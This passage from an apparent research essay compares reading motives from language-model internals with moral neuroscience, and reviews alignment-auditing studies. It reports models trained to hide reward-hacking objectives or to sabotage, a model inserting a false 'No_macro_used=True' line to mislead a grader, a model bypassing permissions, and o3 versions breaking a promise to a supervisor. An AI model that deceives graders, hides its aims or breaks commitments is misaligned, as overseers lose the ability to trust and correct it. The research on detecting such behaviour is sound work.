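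The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. This worked well, even for types of prompt not included in the training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were both trained on the same data about one of them, they predicted that model's behaviour equally accurately. The training had apparently taught them facts about how the model tends to behave, and there was no sign that either used its own internal states to make predictions. A trained model's correct report that it spoke up because someone was in danger may therefore be based only on information that a well-informed observer could also have.

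The study has limits as a test of motives. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and their causes lay in the wording of the prompt. The predictors could only read activations, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the study, a co-author called the result a fair test and a reason to think less of the tools, but added that they should be most useful where researchers cannot easily learn the answer from behaviour. For example, a model might refrain from seriously hurting someone only because it suspects a test, and researchers would find this hard to check by staging a realistic opportunity for serious harm.

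### What a model "knew"

Developers already base claims about models' motives on such tools. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety. Karvonen and colleagues quote claims from recent system cards that one model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior" and that another "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy".

They give several reasons for caution. Researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive. A claim about what a model believed also tends to imply what it would have done if it had believed something else. If a model thought its bypass was legitimate, that is reassuring only if it would have stopped on learning that the bypass was forbidden, and testing this requires an experiment. Finally, most system cards don't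 report what someone would have concluded from the conversation alone.

An example from Claude Mythos Preview shows why this last comparison matters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was told not to use macros in some code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The natural-language autoencoder described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about being graded. Anyone reading the code could see that the line was false and suspect an attempt to mislead, so the tool added only the idea that the model had a grader in mind. Researchers could test this by telling the model that nobody would check for macros and seeing whether it still added the line.

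Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. It can be informative if a tool's output mentions concealment unprompted. The more sophisticated behaviour described in system cards may have clearer representations than a coding mistake does. But until the tools do better on questions with known answers, the researchers would treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

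### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

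One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misconduct by reading the text. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

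Monitoring a model requires less accurate labels than explaining its motives. A monitor is useful if its alarms go off more often when something is wrong, because someone can then read the conversation and investigate. This is true even if the "deception" it reports is only a discrepancy that the model has noticed. But a claim that the model acted in order to deceive depends on the label being correct.

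### Checks for a moral label

Before treating a feature or a description as evidence of honesty or care, researchers could require the following:

1. *A blind labeller.* Whoever writes the label sees passages from the whole range of activations and doesn't know which motive the researchers are looking for. With an oracle, they ask several neutral versions of the question.
2. *Rival labels.* The moral label predicts activations on new texts better than its closest rivals, including a topic, a tone and a single word.
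3. *Other autoencoders.* A similar feature appears with different starting weights and at different sizes, and a random copy of the network has no equally good match.
4. *The model's own conduct.* The feature is active when the model tells the woman about her losses in plain figures, and much less so when it summarises an essay on honesty.
5. *Timing.* It becomes active before the model has committed itself to an answer.
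6. *A reader without the tool.* Someone who knows the label's activations predicts the model's behaviour better than someone who has read only the conversation.
7. *Intervention.* Changing the feature changes what the model does in the way that the label predicts, with the causal controls described earlier.
8. *False alarms.* The researchers report how often the feature is active when the motive is absent, a figure that matters just as much when people infer motives from brain scans.

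The "bad news" feature from the worked example would fail the second check. A feature for truth-telling in stories could pass the first three and fail the fourth.

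## Reading human motives from the brain

Since the early 2000s, moral neuroscientists have scanned the brains of people as they made moral judgments, gave or cheated, and tried to infer their motives. Most have used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that lag behind brain activity, and each unit of the image covers millions of neurons (Díaz, 2019, *Using fMRI in experimental philosophy*). Interpretability researchers have much better data on neural networks, but they too have to infer a motive from an internal event.

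### From a brain region to a mental process

Suppose a woman gives money to a stranger, and a region that is often active when people feel pleasure becomes active. It is tempting to conclude that she enjoyed giving. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this *reverse inference*, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a region that earlier studies linked to it. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, because other processes may activate the same region. But the activity can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

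P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / P(active)

P(active) = P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of cases that involve a particular mental process and 40% of cases that don't, and that half of all cases involve the process. In 200 cases, the region will be active in 80 of the 100 with the process and 40 of the 100 without it. The process is therefore present in 80 of the 120 cases with activity, or 67%. If only one case in ten involved the process, activity would raise the probability from 10% to just 18%. If the region were more selective, and active in only 5% of cases without the process, activity would raise the probability from 50% to 94%.

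Poldrack tested a textbook example, the link between Broca's area and language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't. If the chance that language is involved starts at 50%, activity there raises it to 69%. The odds increase by a factor of 2.3, which is called the *Bayes factor*, and by convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. Poldrack found that smaller regions were more selective, and suggested that networks of regions might be too.

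### Choosing between two explanations

Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, argue that critics have overstated the importance of such figures. Researchers seldom need to rule out everything that could activate a region. They usually want to know which of two explanations of the same behaviour is more likely in a particular task.

The main example is a 2001 experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues on moral dilemmas. In two of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say they would flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but they would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. They may be applying a rule against using people as a means, or the thought of pushing someone may upset them. Greene and colleagues found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions linked to emotion,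 and less in regions linked to working memory, than dilemmas like the switch.

Brain regions linked to emotion also do other things. The amygdala, for example, responds to strong smells, faces and sexual images. Del Pinal and Nathan think these other responses can be ignored here because the two dilemmas don't differ in any of these features. If ignoring them lowered the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 40% to 10%, activity would raise a 50% chance to 89% instead of 67%.

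Díaz is less optimistic. He looked up the regions from Greene's experiment in Neurosynth, a database that links brain locations to words in the abstracts of fMRI studies. Only one region was consistently associated with emotion. When a study reported activity there, the probability that its abstract contained the word "emotional" was 0.71, compared with 0.85 for "mentalizing" (working out what others think) and 0.82 for "moral". Díaz also points out that people may apply a rule and be upset at the same time.

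Del Pinal and Nathan anticipated this last point, arguing that finding emotion gives more support to an explanation that requires it than to one that only allows it. That is correct, but the difference may be tiny. If people who apply the rule are also upset 90% of the time, the Bayes factor is only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The dispute continues, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) objects that regions with many functions provide only a weak test of the theory that Greene and colleagues developed from such experiments.

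### The same gift for different reasons

In 2016 Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues at the University of Zurich published an experiment in *Science* that compared just two motives and examined a network of brain regions. They paired each of 34 women with two partners, who were secretly working for the experimenters. The 18 women in the empathy group repeatedly watched one partner receive painful electric shocks. The 16 women in the reciprocity group each had one partner who gave up money several times to spare her a shock. The other partner did nothing of this kind and served as a baseline. Women in both groups received the same number of shocks.

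Each woman then lay in the scanner and repeatedly divided money between herself and one of her partners. She could take the option that paid her most or give up some of her own money to give the partner more. Both groups faced the same choices. They were more generous to the partner who had helped them or had suffered than to the baseline partner, and the increase was about the same for both motives. An economist who equates people's preferences with their choices would therefore see no difference between the motives to explain. A similar functionalist argument about networks comes up later.

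The women's reported feelings suggest that the experimenters induced the motives they intended. In the empathy group, those who felt worse while watching the shocks gave more often (r = −0.51 between how good they felt and how often they gave). In the reciprocity group, those who felt better after their partner's sacrifice gave more often (r = 0.57).

Hein and colleagues first looked for regions that were more active during one kind of giving than the other, and found none, even with a very lenient threshold. Compared with giving to the baseline partner, both kinds increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum. Earlier studies had linked the insula to distress and the striatum to reward, among other things.

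### From activity to connections

Two regions can have the same average activity in two situations but interact differently. The readings in this table are invented.

| Situation | Insula at four moments | Striatum at four moments | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 and 2 |
| B | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 and 2 |

Activity in the striatum rises with activity in the insula in situation A, but falls as insula activity rises in situation B. A researcher who compared only average activity would miss this difference.

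Such patterns don't show which region influences which. To estimate that, Hein and colleagues used *dynamic causal modelling*. Researchers using this method write a small model of how each region's activity changes in response to the other regions and to inputs from outside the network. For the striatum, leaving out some terms, the model looks like this:

rate of change = a × (insula activity) + b × (cingulate activity) + c × (outside input)

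A computer then finds the values of a, b and c that best reproduce the recorded signals. A positive a means that activity in the insula tends to increase activity in the striatum. These connections are estimates from a model, like the arrows in an attribution graph. Nobody has tested them by changing activity in one region and measuring the effect on another.

The full model had four connections and three outside inputs, so it gave seven numbers for each woman. The researchers subtracted her values for giving to the baseline partner and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They tested it on each woman after training it on the others. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on behaviour and on regional activity.

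| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Increase in giving over baseline | 41% |
| Activity in the three regions | 55.2% |
| All seven connections and inputs | 68.4% |
| The three most informative connections | 77% |

Only the last two results were significantly better than chance. The most informative connection ran from the insula to the striatum. It was positive when women gave out of reciprocity (0.34) and slightly negative when they gave out of empathy (−0.08).

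Hein and colleagues concluded that activity in these regions contains no information about motives. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because with 34 people, the difference between 55.2% and 68.4% is only four or five correct classifications. Behaviour may also have been more informative than the 41% suggests. When the researchers added how often each woman gave to her baseline partner, accuracy rose to 64.2%, just short of significance. Adding the same measure to the connections raised accuracy to 83%.

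If the classifier was equally accurate for both motives, the main result of 68.4% accuracy corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2.2 (0.684/0.316) on Poldrack's measure. A woman's connections are then about as good a guide to her motive as activity in Broca's area is to language. An accuracy of 77% corresponds to 3.3, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers picked the three best connections using the same 34 women.

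The connections also did not differ significantly between giving out of induced empathy and giving to the baseline partner. So this method might detect reciprocity, but not whether someone gave because she had just watched a person suffer or because she is usually generous.

### Known motives and a single sample

Alex Gamma, who worked at the same university, criticised the experiment on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. Gamma described the exchange in *Contribute to this pubpeer discussion!*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Gamma objected to the paper's title, *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*, because the researchers had trained the classifier on motives they already knew. The sample was small and all female. The analysis also involved choices among three regions, seven parameters and 28 candidate models, which gave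 the researchers many chances to find a pattern in noise. Above all, they had not tested the classifier on a new sample, and Gamma considered it routine to predict one member of a sample from the rest.

Hein and colleagues replied that if good predictions were so easy, they should also have been able to predict motives from behaviour or regional brain activity. They agreed that it would be "very exciting" to predict motives in new people. Gamma conceded that not just any data will produce a good classifier, but still thought it was easy to find *some* good predictors among many.

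The objection that the motives were already known is a fair criticism of the title but not of the method, because a breath test for alcohol also has to be calibrated on people who have drunk a known amount. The choice of regions is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers found them by comparing giving in both groups with the baseline, which does not favour regions that differ between the motives. The lack of a test on a new sample is a more serious problem, since a breath test that nobody had tried on new drinkers would be of little use.

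Another difficulty is that the classifier's labels record what happened to each woman, not why she gave. A woman whose partner had spared her a shock might have given to return the kindness, or because she had come to like the partner. Women in the reciprocity group did like the helpful partner more than the baseline partner, and those who liked the helpful partner more had a stronger connection from the insula to the striatum (r = 0.59). So the classifier may have detected liking. Hein and colleagues could have tested this by adding a partner whom the women liked for some other reason, such as a shared sense of humour.

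Later work has not settled the matter. *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance to trading off honesty* also reports a link between brain connections and a moral difference between people. When honesty was expensive, people who valued it highly had stronger coupling between parts of the prefrontal cortex. But the experiment involved different regions and a different question, so it is not a replication. In *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of altruistic motivation, which did not include the Zurich experiment. They classified eight of the tasks as borderline or strategic and the rest as altruistic, based on task design rather than brain activity. They left the comparison of empathy with fairness to future research.

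### Resisting temptation or feeling none

In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, Greene and Paxton (2009) looked in the brain for something like Aristotle's distinction between abstaining gladly and abstaining with annoyance. Under their *Will* hypothesis, people are honest because they resist temptation, while under their *Grace* hypothesis, people are honest because they feel no temptation.

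Thirty-five people predicted the results of coin flips while in a brain scanner, winning money for each correct prediction and losing it for each wrong one. In some trials they recorded their prediction beforehand. In others they kept it to themselves and reported afterwards whether they had been right, which let them cheat. To explain this arrangement, the researchers told participants that the study tested whether people can predict the future better in private.

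Fourteen people claimed improbably high accuracy, averaging 84%, and the researchers classified them as dishonest. They classified the 14 people with the lowest claims, averaging 52%, as honest and the remaining seven as ambiguous. The important comparison was between losses that people could have avoided by lying and losses they couldn't avoid.

| Group | Time to report an avoidable loss | Time to report an unavoidable loss | Extra activity for avoidable losses |
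|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 556 ms | 580 ms | None found |
| Dishonest | 800 ms | 611 ms | In regions linked to self-control |

The honest group took no longer to admit a loss when they could have lied than when they couldn't, and their brains showed no sign of extra effort. This supports the Grace hypothesis. All 14 said afterwards that they had known they could cheat, so ignorance doesn't explain their honesty.

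But a person may feel no temptation because they care about honesty or because they don't care about a few dollars. Greene and Paxton say they cannot tell why these people were honest. They do think that extra activity should have appeared if the motive was something like fear of being caught, which would arise only when cheating was possible. This argument is weak with 14 people and an instrument that measures millions of neurons at once. They also acknowledge that the honest group might have felt tempted early in the experiment and then put the idea out of their minds.

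Other studies gave mixed results, and Abe (2020), in *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, describes how Speer and colleagues tried to reconcile them. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* reports that brain regions linked to self-control helped people who usually cheated to be honest, and people who were usually honest to cheat. If so, the same activity on a scan would suggest honesty in one person and cheating in another, and nobody could interpret it without knowing how the person usually behaves.

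### Damage and stimulation

Brain scans show which activity accompanies a choice, but not whether the choice depends on it. Neuroscientists test this by studying people with brain damage or by temporarily disrupting a region with a magnetic pulse, much as interpretability researchers ablate a component of a neural network.

Koenigs and Tranel studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to weigh the value of options. The participants played the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People with this damage rejected unfair offers more often than others did. The region therefore seems to affect whether people will give up money to punish unfairness, but the result doesn't show why. The damage might have made them angrier or less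 interested in money, or left them following a simple rule of treating others as others treat them.

People with damage to the same region are also more willing to approve of pushing someone off the footbridge. Del Pinal and Nathan cite this as evidence that emotion usually causes people to refuse, since these patients have emotional deficits but reason normally. Yet in the ultimatum game, the damage seems to make people less forgiving. Someone who saw only one of these results might give the region a misleading moral label.

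An intervention is more informative when its effect matches what a region is thought to represent. In 2010 Young and colleagues disrupted the temporoparietal junction, which other research had linked to understanding people's beliefs and intentions. Their subjects then judged failed attempts to harm someone less harshly. This makes sense if they gave less weight to intentions, because the intention is what makes a failed attempt wrong. However, the experiment tested how people judge others, not what moves them to act well.

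### From brains to networks

A network's motives may also be easier to find in the connections between representations than in the representations themselves. Suppose two models tell the woman with the coffee company about her losses, and both represent her likely reaction equally strongly. In the approval-seeking model, this representation helps determine whether the losses are mentioned at all, while in the honest model it affects only the tone. A probe of that representation would give the same reading for both. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested almost never described such connections.

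The same Bayes' rule calculation applies to features in a neural network. If a feature labelled "concern for the user" is active in 80% of caring answers and 40% of others, finding it active raises the probability that an answer is caring from 50% to only 67%, however well the label describes the texts that activate the feature. Researchers can measure how often the feature is active on millions of prompts, without depending on a database of published studies. But to calculate its false alarm rate, they still need to know which answers were caring.

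In other ways, networks are much easier to study. Hein and colleagues had to estimate connections from slow changes in blood oxygen, while interpretability researchers can test a connection directly by changing what one component receives from another. Hein and colleagues also had to compare different people, with only 16 or 18 in each group, because a woman who has already given money to her partner may feel differently about giving again. Interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, starting the same conversation a thousand times, because the network has no memory of the previous attempts. They can also copy its weights and compare two interventions on the same network.

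But neuroscientists have the advantage of a reasonable idea of how to induce a motive in people, because most people know what it is like to watch someone suffer or to receive a favour, and subjects can report whether they felt it. Even so, Hein and colleagues found that inducing empathy increased giving only among women who were otherwise rather selfish, while inducing reciprocity did so only among those who were already generous. Researchers have no agreed way to induce a known motive in a network. A prompt that describes someone in pain may make a model care about that person, or it may only make the model write as a caring person would. A classifier trained to recognise the effects of such prompts could tell the prompts apart perfectly without detecting a motive.

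## Tests on networks whose motives are known

Researchers who test an ordinary model for honest motives can't check the result, because nobody knows the model's motives independently of the test. To find out whether a test works, they need networks whose motives they already know. Hein and colleagues did something similar with people when they induced empathy in some women and reciprocity in others. Researchers also need networks that lack the motive, to measure how often the test wrongly detects it.

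*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two benign ones. But an audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

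### Secret instructions and trained-in aims

A quick way to give a model a known aim is to state the aim in a system prompt and hide the prompt from the investigators. But the model may then pursue the aim mainly because it tends to follow instructions. The prompt also stays in the model's context, so a probe might detect the instruction rather than the aim, as some lie detectors did.

Researchers can also train a motive into a network, but they only choose the examples, and the network may learn to match them for some other reason. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including one they describe as "Secretly wants user to become attached". To check that the training had worked, they counted how often a model showed its behaviour in 50 scenarios. A model that had learned to ask personal questions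 and express affection could pass this check without wanting anything from the user, so the check confirms the behaviour but not the motive.

Better evidence of an aim would be new behaviour that serves the aim but was not in the examples.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the networks that score answers during training. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

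Four teams investigated the model without being told its objective, and three found it. The techniques available in the study included sparse autoencoders, and features active in the model helped to reveal the objective. Text that the model wrote in another voice also sometimes revealed something about the biases. This happened in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant.

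In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. They left five biases out of the later training, so the model had only read about them. It learned to exploit these too. A general aim of scoring well would explain this, as would a tendency to do whatever the documents associate with AI models, but a set of separate habits would not.

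One sparse autoencoder feature was active on the documents about biases and also when the replicated model added unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not have suggested a hidden aim. The researchers did not report changing the feature to see whether the behaviour stopped. They also ran no new auditing game, and don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

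Automated investigators have done worse than the human teams. The agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solved the original game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. On the AuditBench models, a simpler agent that could only chat with the target identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the network's activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

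Steering with an honesty direction lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Researchers could tell these confessions were false because they knew the models' behaviours. With an ordinary model, a researcher might have taken such confessions as proof that the direction made it more honest.

### When a student confesses

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found a way to get more accurate confessions. They took 14 AuditBench models that had learned to conceal their behaviour, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on each one's answers to ordinary chat questions. The original models confessed 4%, 7% and 22% of the time on average under three prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees. The copies reached 16%, 40% and 65% at the stage of training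 when they confessed most.

One original model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Its copy was trained on single answers, which can't show such a change, yet it described the habit in detail. Removing every answer that openly showed a hidden behaviour from the training data also did not significantly change how often the copies confessed. The copies apparently learned about the behaviour from subtler patterns in the answers, but picked up less of the tendency to conceal it.

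Whether a model knows a description of its motives can therefore differ from whether it will admit that the description fits. Neither shows that the model acts from the motive described. As a control, the researchers trained a copy on answers from a model with no hidden behaviour. When pressed to name a goal, this copy sometimes invented one about keeping users engaged. A judge counted 16.5% of its answers as confessions of wanting users to become attached, compared with 100% for the copy of the model with that behaviour.

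### The same training for different reasons

A stricter test uses two models that behave alike but for different reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) made such a pair in *Model Spec Midtraining* from copies of a small Llama model. They trained one copy on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy also favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

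In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to make this effect fail. They used two models that assigned crews to trading voyages. They trained one on text about a charter that shares work out fairly and never mentions cost, and the other on text about maximising profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the charter and profit favoured different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second followed profit 92% of the time.

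The researchers then changed 164 of the training examples (2%) to favour the opposing motive and repeated the training. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model followed profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers were as accurate about the charter as before and still expressed a preference for rules over profit. Anyone who relied on what the model had read, or on how it described itself, would have been wrong about why it chose a crew.

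Matched networks can also show whether internal evidence identifies a cause of behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither, so a network could learn to count or to check the nesting. The researchers could tell which rule a network followed by testing it on strings such as "))((", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested. Networks with attention heads that tracked misplaced brackets in ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on these new strings. But when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, networks with the most common kind of these heads followed the nesting rule better. A feature found in every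 honest model and no flattering one might likewise predict honesty while hindering it.

### Changing what a model believes is rewarded

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the comparison that matters for honesty. It tries to distinguish a model that does what its users or developers want from one that does whatever the *grader*, the automatic process that scores it, rewards. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users or developers want.

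The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on documents saying that the grader rewards a certain coding style f while users prefer the alternative, and another on documents saying the reverse. The measure, before a conversion to log-odds, is

gap = P(f, if the grader wants f and users don't) − P(f, if users want f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Changing only one party's preference had not worked. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a particular style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

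To validate the measure, researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they first instructed a model to serve the chosen party, then removed the instruction from its reasoning and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing this party was a goal in itself. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three models, and the grader-pleasing model favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

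Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the measure, with some independent support: this model had also learned its aim least well by their other checks. But testing a measure on models with known motives is of little use if researchers can blame the training whenever the result is wrong, so they should decide which models count before they run the test.

The researchers also applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

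### Deliberately or by mistake

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes using a pair of models to test methods for investigating bad conduct. The models, M and M′, take the same harmful action, M deliberately and M′ by mistake. A good method should produce a report that incriminates M but not M′.

The essay describes a rough attempt in which M had to repay a friend called Jack Thompson but also had secret instructions to send money to an account spelled "thompsom". To make M′, the researchers had a model repay the friend normally, then changed "thompson" to "thompsom" throughout the record, so that M′ appears to have paid the wrong account in good faith.

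The essay calls this version hacky. If M's record still contains the friend's real address, a reader can tell M from M′ by comparing spellings. M′ also made no mistake when it acted, because the error came from the editing, so activations recorded during the original run would show a model paying the right person. A test of internal evidence would need an M′ that misreads the address when it acts.

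### A proposed pair of honest models

The same idea could be used to test criteria for honesty. None of the studies above has carried out the design proposed here, which needs two models that are equally honest in all ordinary tests. The *listener model* tells the truth because it weighs whether the listener would be misled. The *approval model* tells the truth because it wants approval from a judge who rewards honesty.

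1. Two copies of one model practise on the same prompts. Each prompt contains a chart, two accurate captions, a description of the reader, and a note on the judge's taste in captions. Training rewards the first copy for the caption less likely to mislead that reader, and the second for the caption the judge would like.
2. Both copies read the same documents saying that the judge rewards honesty in conversation. They then train on the same honest conversations.
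3. The researchers check that the models are equally honest and equally capable.
4. One group makes extra copies that believe the judge now prefers reassurance. It keeps only pairs in which this makes the approval model less honest and leaves the listener model as it was.
5. A second group, which doesn't know which model is which, applies the criteria to the original pair.

The table shows what each of the six criteria predicts when the woman with the coffee company asks about her plan.

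| Criterion | Listener model | Approval model |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Represents the loss and what she will believe | Represents the same things |
| Use | Warns less if researchers suppress what she will believe | Also warns less, because it needs this to predict the judge's opinion |
| The right content | Still warns if the represented judge prefers reassurance | Stops warning |
| Generality | Uses the same mechanism for symptoms and novels | Does so too |
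| Exclusion of rivals | The evidence would be surprising if it wanted approval | The evidence would be surprising if it cared about misleading her |
| Wanted for itself | Still warns if a top rating is guaranteed, but has less reason to if her accountant is about to explain the loss | Has no reason to warn if a top rating is guaranteed, but still warns if the accountant will explain |

The approval model would satisfy presence, use and generality, so a researcher who relied on those three would call it honest. It would also pass the test proposed earlier for honesty, in which E measures how much less likely a model is to say a misleading sentence when it represents that the woman would be misled. A judge who rewards honesty would dislike the sentence, so E would be negative for both models. The researchers need to hold the represented opinion of the judge fixed:

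E_fixed = P(says s, "misled", judge approves) − P(says s, "not misled", judge approves)

To illustrate with invented numbers, E might be −70 percentage points for the listener model and −68 for the approval model, while E_fixed might be −66 and −5 respectively. Only the listener model would then still respond strongly to the listener being misled when the judge wouldn't mind.

### Where the training could fail

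The two models might end up with the same motive. Most assistants have already been trained to be honest, and practice with captions may not undo that. The approval model could then have both motives, and would stay honest when researchers removed its interest in the judge. The shared conversations could also favour one motive by accident, and in the experiment with trading crews 2% of the examples was enough to do this. The training method also matters. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation of examples, on a model that answered without reasoning first, whether the model had read about the charter made only an 8-point difference.

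Alternatively, the models might differ in ways unrelated to motive. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models on how often each quirk appeared, but the training method still strongly affected how easily interpretability tools found it. Training can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a gentler method to retrain 80 published models that had hidden decision rules. One tool improved most at finding the rules in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

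The second group might therefore identify the approval model from traces of its caption training. To guard against this, the researchers could make several pairs with different methods and random starting points. They could also add a pair whose caption training differed just as much, but in a way unrelated to readers or judges, such as a preference for short captions over long ones. If applying a criterion to that pair led the second group to infer different motives, the criterion would be detecting the difference in training.

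Even in a clean pair, the listener model might avoid misleading people only because it expects its trainers to approve. To test for this, the group that checks the pairs would also have to change the model's beliefs about its trainers. A criterion that passes all these tests would still have been shown to work only on motives that researchers implanted. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a tool that succeeds with implanted behaviours would also succeed with those that arise naturally.

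## Whether imitating virtue well enough is virtue

We can tell the listener model from the approval model because they behave differently in some situations. If the judge prefers reassurance, only the listener model still tells the truth. A better imitation of an honest person would pass that test too. Suppose a woman called Ruth is thoroughly honest and kind, and a system does exactly what she would do in every situation it could face, including those nobody will ever test. Does the system lack anything that Ruth has?

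The table of five motives raised this question, because a good enough script for an honest adviser matched honesty in every row. No existing model comes close to such a match, but if a system behaved exactly as an honest one would in every situation, any remaining difference would have to lie in how it produces that behaviour.

### Three systems that answer alike

Ned Block imagined the simplest system of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is finite because the number of words is finite. Each time the user types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types that conversation's next line. Block suggests that the programmers write the replies of one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha. If they chose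 Ruth, the machine would tell the woman with the coffee company that she loses $6 on every box, even though it only matches strings of letters.

Block also describes a robot that contains a description of someone's psychology where the brain would be. A computer deduces from the description what the person would do, and the robot does it. Given a description of Ruth, the computer would deduce that she would notice the cost table and speak up, so the robot would speak up.

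A third system contains nothing about Ruth. It represents the woman's plan and what she knows, predicts how she would fare after each possible reply, and chooses its reply on that basis.

| System | What it stores | How it arrives at the warning | A change that would stop the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Conversations | Finds the ones that match so far | Rewriting the entries for this conversation, which leaves all the others as they were |
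| Predictor | A description of Ruth | Deduces what Ruth would say | Rewriting the description so that Ruth doesn't mind other people's losses |
| Weigher | Facts about people and what is good for them | Compares how the woman would fare | Reducing the weight it gives to her good |

### The argument that nothing is missing

Someone who thinks that all three systems have Ruth's motives could argue like this:

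1. A motive is a functional role, which means that a system has the motive if something in it has the right causes and effects.
2. A system that imitates a good person perfectly in every situation must contain something with that role.
3. So the system has the good person's motive.

The claim that motives are functional roles is a form of *functionalism*, the view that causal roles define mental states. On this view, concern for someone is whatever state arises from signs that they may come to harm and, combined with beliefs about how to help, leads to helping. Block gives a reason to take this view seriously. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films, and then learned that their minds worked by quite different mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they had never been intelligent. It would be just as chauvinistic to conclude that they had never been kind.

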